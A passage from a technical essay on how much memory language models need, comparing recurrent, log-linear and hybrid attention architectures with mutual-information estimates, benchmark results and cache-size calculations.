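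This dependence involves more than topic and vocabulary. Lufkin and colleagues cut the earlier text into chunks and shuffled all but the nearest one. The shuffled text was less useful for prediction, and smaller chunks made it less useful still. A model that kept only the words it had read, and not their order, would therefore lose some of the useful information.

Computer code and formal proofs did not follow the power law. In code, each doubling of the context helped about equally up to roughly 1 KiB, and less beyond that. A rule for state size based on prose may therefore be wrong for a model that mostly processes code.

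Lufkin and colleagues also estimated a lower bound on the true mutual information between two adjacent windows of text:

| Length of each window | Books | Scientific documents | Books, bits per byte |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 KiB | 101 bits | 107 bits | 0.099 |
| 16 KiB | 600 bits | 599 bits | 0.037 |
| 64 KiB | 1,282 bits | 1,089 bits | 0.020 |

These figures are not guaranteed minimums, because the calculation compares each genuine earlier window with only 288 windows from elsewhere. A sample of that size would probably miss a rare unrelated window that fit very well, and including one would lower the bound. The figures were still fairly close to the models' direct estimates.

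The last column shows that average prediction depends little on a long memory. Suppose a model reads 64 KiB of a book, clears its state, and then reads the next 64 KiB. By this estimate, clearing the state raises its average loss over the second window by about 0.02 bits per byte, or 0.08 bits per token.

### Experiments with growing texts

Chen and colleagues tested their condition by training Mamba, Mamba-2 and GPT-2, an early Transformer design, on artificial sequences of 256, 1,024 and 4,096 steps. They built the sequences from random numbers whose mutual information follows a power law like that of language. Because they knew the exact probabilities, they could measure how far each model's predictions were from the best possible ones. GPT-2 was about equally accurate at all lengths and positions. The smaller Mamba and Mamba-2 models got worse on longer sequences, and only much larger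 ones did about as well as GPT-2 at 4,096 steps.

They then trained models on stretches of 4,096 tokens from old books. The average losses, in nats per token, were:

| Model | Loss |
|---|---|
| GPT-2, 125 million parameters | 2.977 |
| Mamba, 130 million | 3.111 |
| GPT-2 Medium, 355 million | 2.771 |
| Mamba, 370 million | 2.875 |
| Mamba, 790 million | 2.766 |

The smallest GPT-2 and Mamba models did about equally well near the start of a text, and GPT-2 did better later. The theory predicts this pattern, but the gap can't be due to Mamba's state being too small to hold the mutual information. The smallest Mamba's state has 24 layers of 1,536 channels with 16 numbers each, or about 590,000 numbers. At 0.4 bits per number, it could hold about 236,000 bits, more than 100 times the estimated 2,000 bits of mutual information in a text of this length. The larger Mamba models had more parameters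 as well as more state, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of state size. The results could be explained at least as well by models having difficulty learning to use the state.

### Good average prediction, bad lookup

The state a model needs can be far larger than the mutual information, which is only a minimum. Suppose the first part of a text is N random bits, and the second part gives a random position and the bit stored there. The position is independent of the first part, so the mutual information between the two parts is one bit. But a model must keep all N bits to predict the right one every time, as in the index problem above.

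A small state therefore hurts prediction only slightly on average but badly in the worst case. A model that stored nothing would have one extra bit of prediction loss over the whole text, however large N was, but it would answer the question correctly only half the time.

Ordinary text contains milder versions of this, such as the rare repeated pairs that Lindqvist and Orvieto studied. Even if the gap between DeltaNet and softmax attention at long distances applied to every token that completes such a pair, it would add less than 0.01 nats to the average loss. But a user who asks for a particular surname or number would notice a much bigger difference.

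The power law is therefore a poor guide to how much memory a useful assistant needs. People ask about arbitrary details much more often than books repeat them, and the counting limit applies to such details, so the state must grow in proportion to the number of separate facts.

### A memory that grows with the logarithm of length

Some designs let the memory grow without storing every token separately. In *Log-Linear Attention* (Guo and colleagues, 2025), the model divides the text so far into buckets and keeps one linear-attention matrix for each. Recent tokens are in small buckets and older ones in large buckets. In a simplified form, the bucket sizes follow the binary digits of the number of tokens:

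| Tokens read | Bucket sizes, oldest first |
|---|---|
| 12 | 8, 4 |
| 13 | 8, 4, 1 |
| 14 | 8, 4, 2 |
| 15 | 8, 4, 2, 1 |
| 16 | 16 |

Each new token starts a bucket of its own. Whenever two buckets have the same size, the model merges them by combining their matrices, just as adding 1 to a binary number carries a digit. To produce an output, it reads every matrix with the current query and adds the results:

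o_t = Σ_ℓ λ_t^(ℓ) (S_t^(ℓ))ᵀ q_t

where S_t^(ℓ) is the matrix for level ℓ and the weight λ_t^(ℓ) controls how much that level contributes. If all the weights are equal, the sum is the same as ordinary linear attention with a single matrix. The model gains something only by learning to treat recent and distant text differently.

A text of a million tokens needs at most 20 matrices. If keys and values each have 128 numbers, these matrices hold about 330,000 numbers per head, while the cache of a softmax head with the same widths holds 256 million. Training time for a text of T tokens grows as T log T, which is slightly faster growth than with linear attention.

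Logarithmic growth is slower than any power law, so for long enough texts this design does not meet the condition of Chen and colleagues. Between 1,000 and a million tokens, the maximum number of matrices doubles from 10 to 20, while a quantity that grows as L^0.6 increases 63-fold. The design also does not solve the lookup problem for old facts, because half a million tokens may share one matrix. It mainly protects recent text from interference by earlier text.

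Two follow-ups are meant to use the hierarchy better. *Adaptive Memory Decay for Log-Linear Attention* (2026) computes the weights λ with a small neural network, so that they depend more on the current input. *Bilateral Log-Linear Attention* (2026) adds a second set of buckets anchored at the start of the text.

### Hybrid models

Hybrid models use a simpler method, keeping softmax attention in some of their layers. Their memory still grows in proportion to the text's length, but more slowly than a full Transformer's.

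*An Empirical Study of Mamba-based Language Models* (Waleffe et al., 2024) was an early large comparison of a Transformer, a pure Mamba-2 model and a hybrid of the two, each with 8 billion parameters and trained on 3.5 trillion tokens. The hybrid scored higher than the Transformer on all 12 standard language tasks. The models were also tested on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects, with five solved examples before each question. On this test, the hybrid scored higher than the pure Mamba-2 model throughout training, but lower than the Transformer at first.

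Kimi Linear, from the Chinese company Moonshot, has 48 billion parameters and uses 3 billion of them for each token. It has three layers of Kimi Delta Attention, the gated delta-rule update described earlier, for every layer of multi-head latent attention (MLA). MLA is a form of softmax attention that stores one compressed vector per token instead of separate keys and values. Zhang and colleagues trained the hybrid and a model with MLA in every layer with the same recipe, and the hybrid did better on all the tasks they evaluated, with both short and long texts.

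On RULER, a set of artificial tasks such as finding hidden facts in long texts, Kimi Linear scored 84.3 at 128,000 tokens and ran about four times as fast as the full-attention model. At a million tokens, it generated each token about six times as fast. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, it scored 51.0, against 47.2 for full MLA and 47.9 for a hybrid with Gated DeltaNet layers. Those prompts had at most about 4,000 tokens, so this gain has little to do with long memory, and the recurrent layers seem to do more than reduce the size of the cache.

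In *Olmo Hybrid*, Merrill and colleagues (2026) argue on theoretical grounds that a hybrid model can express more than its recurrent and attention layers can separately, and that this improves how performance scales with training. For example, recurrent layers can track something that changes at every step, while attention layers can retrieve exact tokens. This argument is about what a model can compute, so it would apply even if memory use didn't matter.

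Lufkin and colleagues' measurements also suggest that hybrids lose little long-range information in ordinary prose. One of their four models, Qwen3.5-9B, has 24 recurrent layers and 8 attention layers, while Llama-3.1-8B uses attention in all 32. In books, the mutual information estimated with the two models grew with almost the same exponent, 0.66 and 0.65.

### What a hybrid saves

Kimi Linear saves up to 75% of cache memory because only one layer in four stores anything per token. *Translating KV Caches Between Hybrid-Attention Language Models* (2026) reports that an MLA layer in this model caches 576 numbers per token. At 16 bits per number, four such layers would need 4.6 gigabytes for a million tokens, while three recurrent layers and one MLA layer need about 1.15 gigabytes plus a small fixed state.

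Qwen3.5-4B and Llama-3.1-8B make a convenient whole-model comparison, because each of their attention layers stores 2,048 numbers per token. For a text of 128,000 tokens at 16 bits per number:

| Model | Layers with a cache | Cache per token | Total cache | Fixed recurrent state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32 of 32 | 131,072 bytes | 16.8 GB | none |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 8 of 32 | 32,768 bytes | 4.2 GB | 25 MB |

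Nearly all of the hybrid's memory at this length is still cache, which grows with the text. A hybrid uses less of this growing memory but doesn't eliminate it, so its success doesn't show that a fixed state is enough.

### Why developers keep some attention

Several large models released in 2026 combine recurrent layers with attention. Moonshot's Kimi K3, by far the largest open-weight model when it came out in July, has 69 layers of Kimi Delta Attention and 24 of MLA, according to Raschka. GLM-5.3-Flash also uses Kimi Delta Attention for its recurrent layers, while Qwen3.5 and Qwen3.8 use Gated DeltaNet. Other models do not, such as Meta's Muse Glimmer 30B, which combines local attention, covering only nearby tokens, with global attention.

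Zhang and colleagues at Moonshot write that linear attention has historically done worse than softmax attention at language modelling, even on short sequences, because of its limited expressiveness. Running out of room in the state is unlikely to explain the gap on short sequences. But they also see storage as a constraint, since they describe Kimi Delta Attention as a way to make better use of a recurrent network's "limited finite-state" memory.

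The move to recurrent layers is mainly evidence about efficiency. Raschka counts Kimi Delta Attention among several changes that make K3 more efficient to run. A developer who replaces three-quarters of the attention layers has found that their benefit didn't justify the resources they used, but this doesn't show that the model never needed them.

The remaining attention layers are better evidence about whether ordinary text needs a growing state. Removing them would cut costs, yet the makers of these models have kept attention in roughly one layer in four. But this choice doesn't show why the layers are needed. They might supply storage that a fixed state lacks, or they might just make recall easier to learn, since ordinary training often fails to teach recurrent layers to recall what their state could hold.

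The November update, Kimi K3.1 Pro, reduces the computation needed to read earlier tokens. It keeps all 69 recurrent layers and changes the other 24 to sparse attention, in which a learned index selects up to 2,048 earlier positions for each query. Tokens that the index skips remain available for the next step. Moonshot has therefore decided that one step can use only a small part of the past, but that the model should not have to discard the rest in advance.
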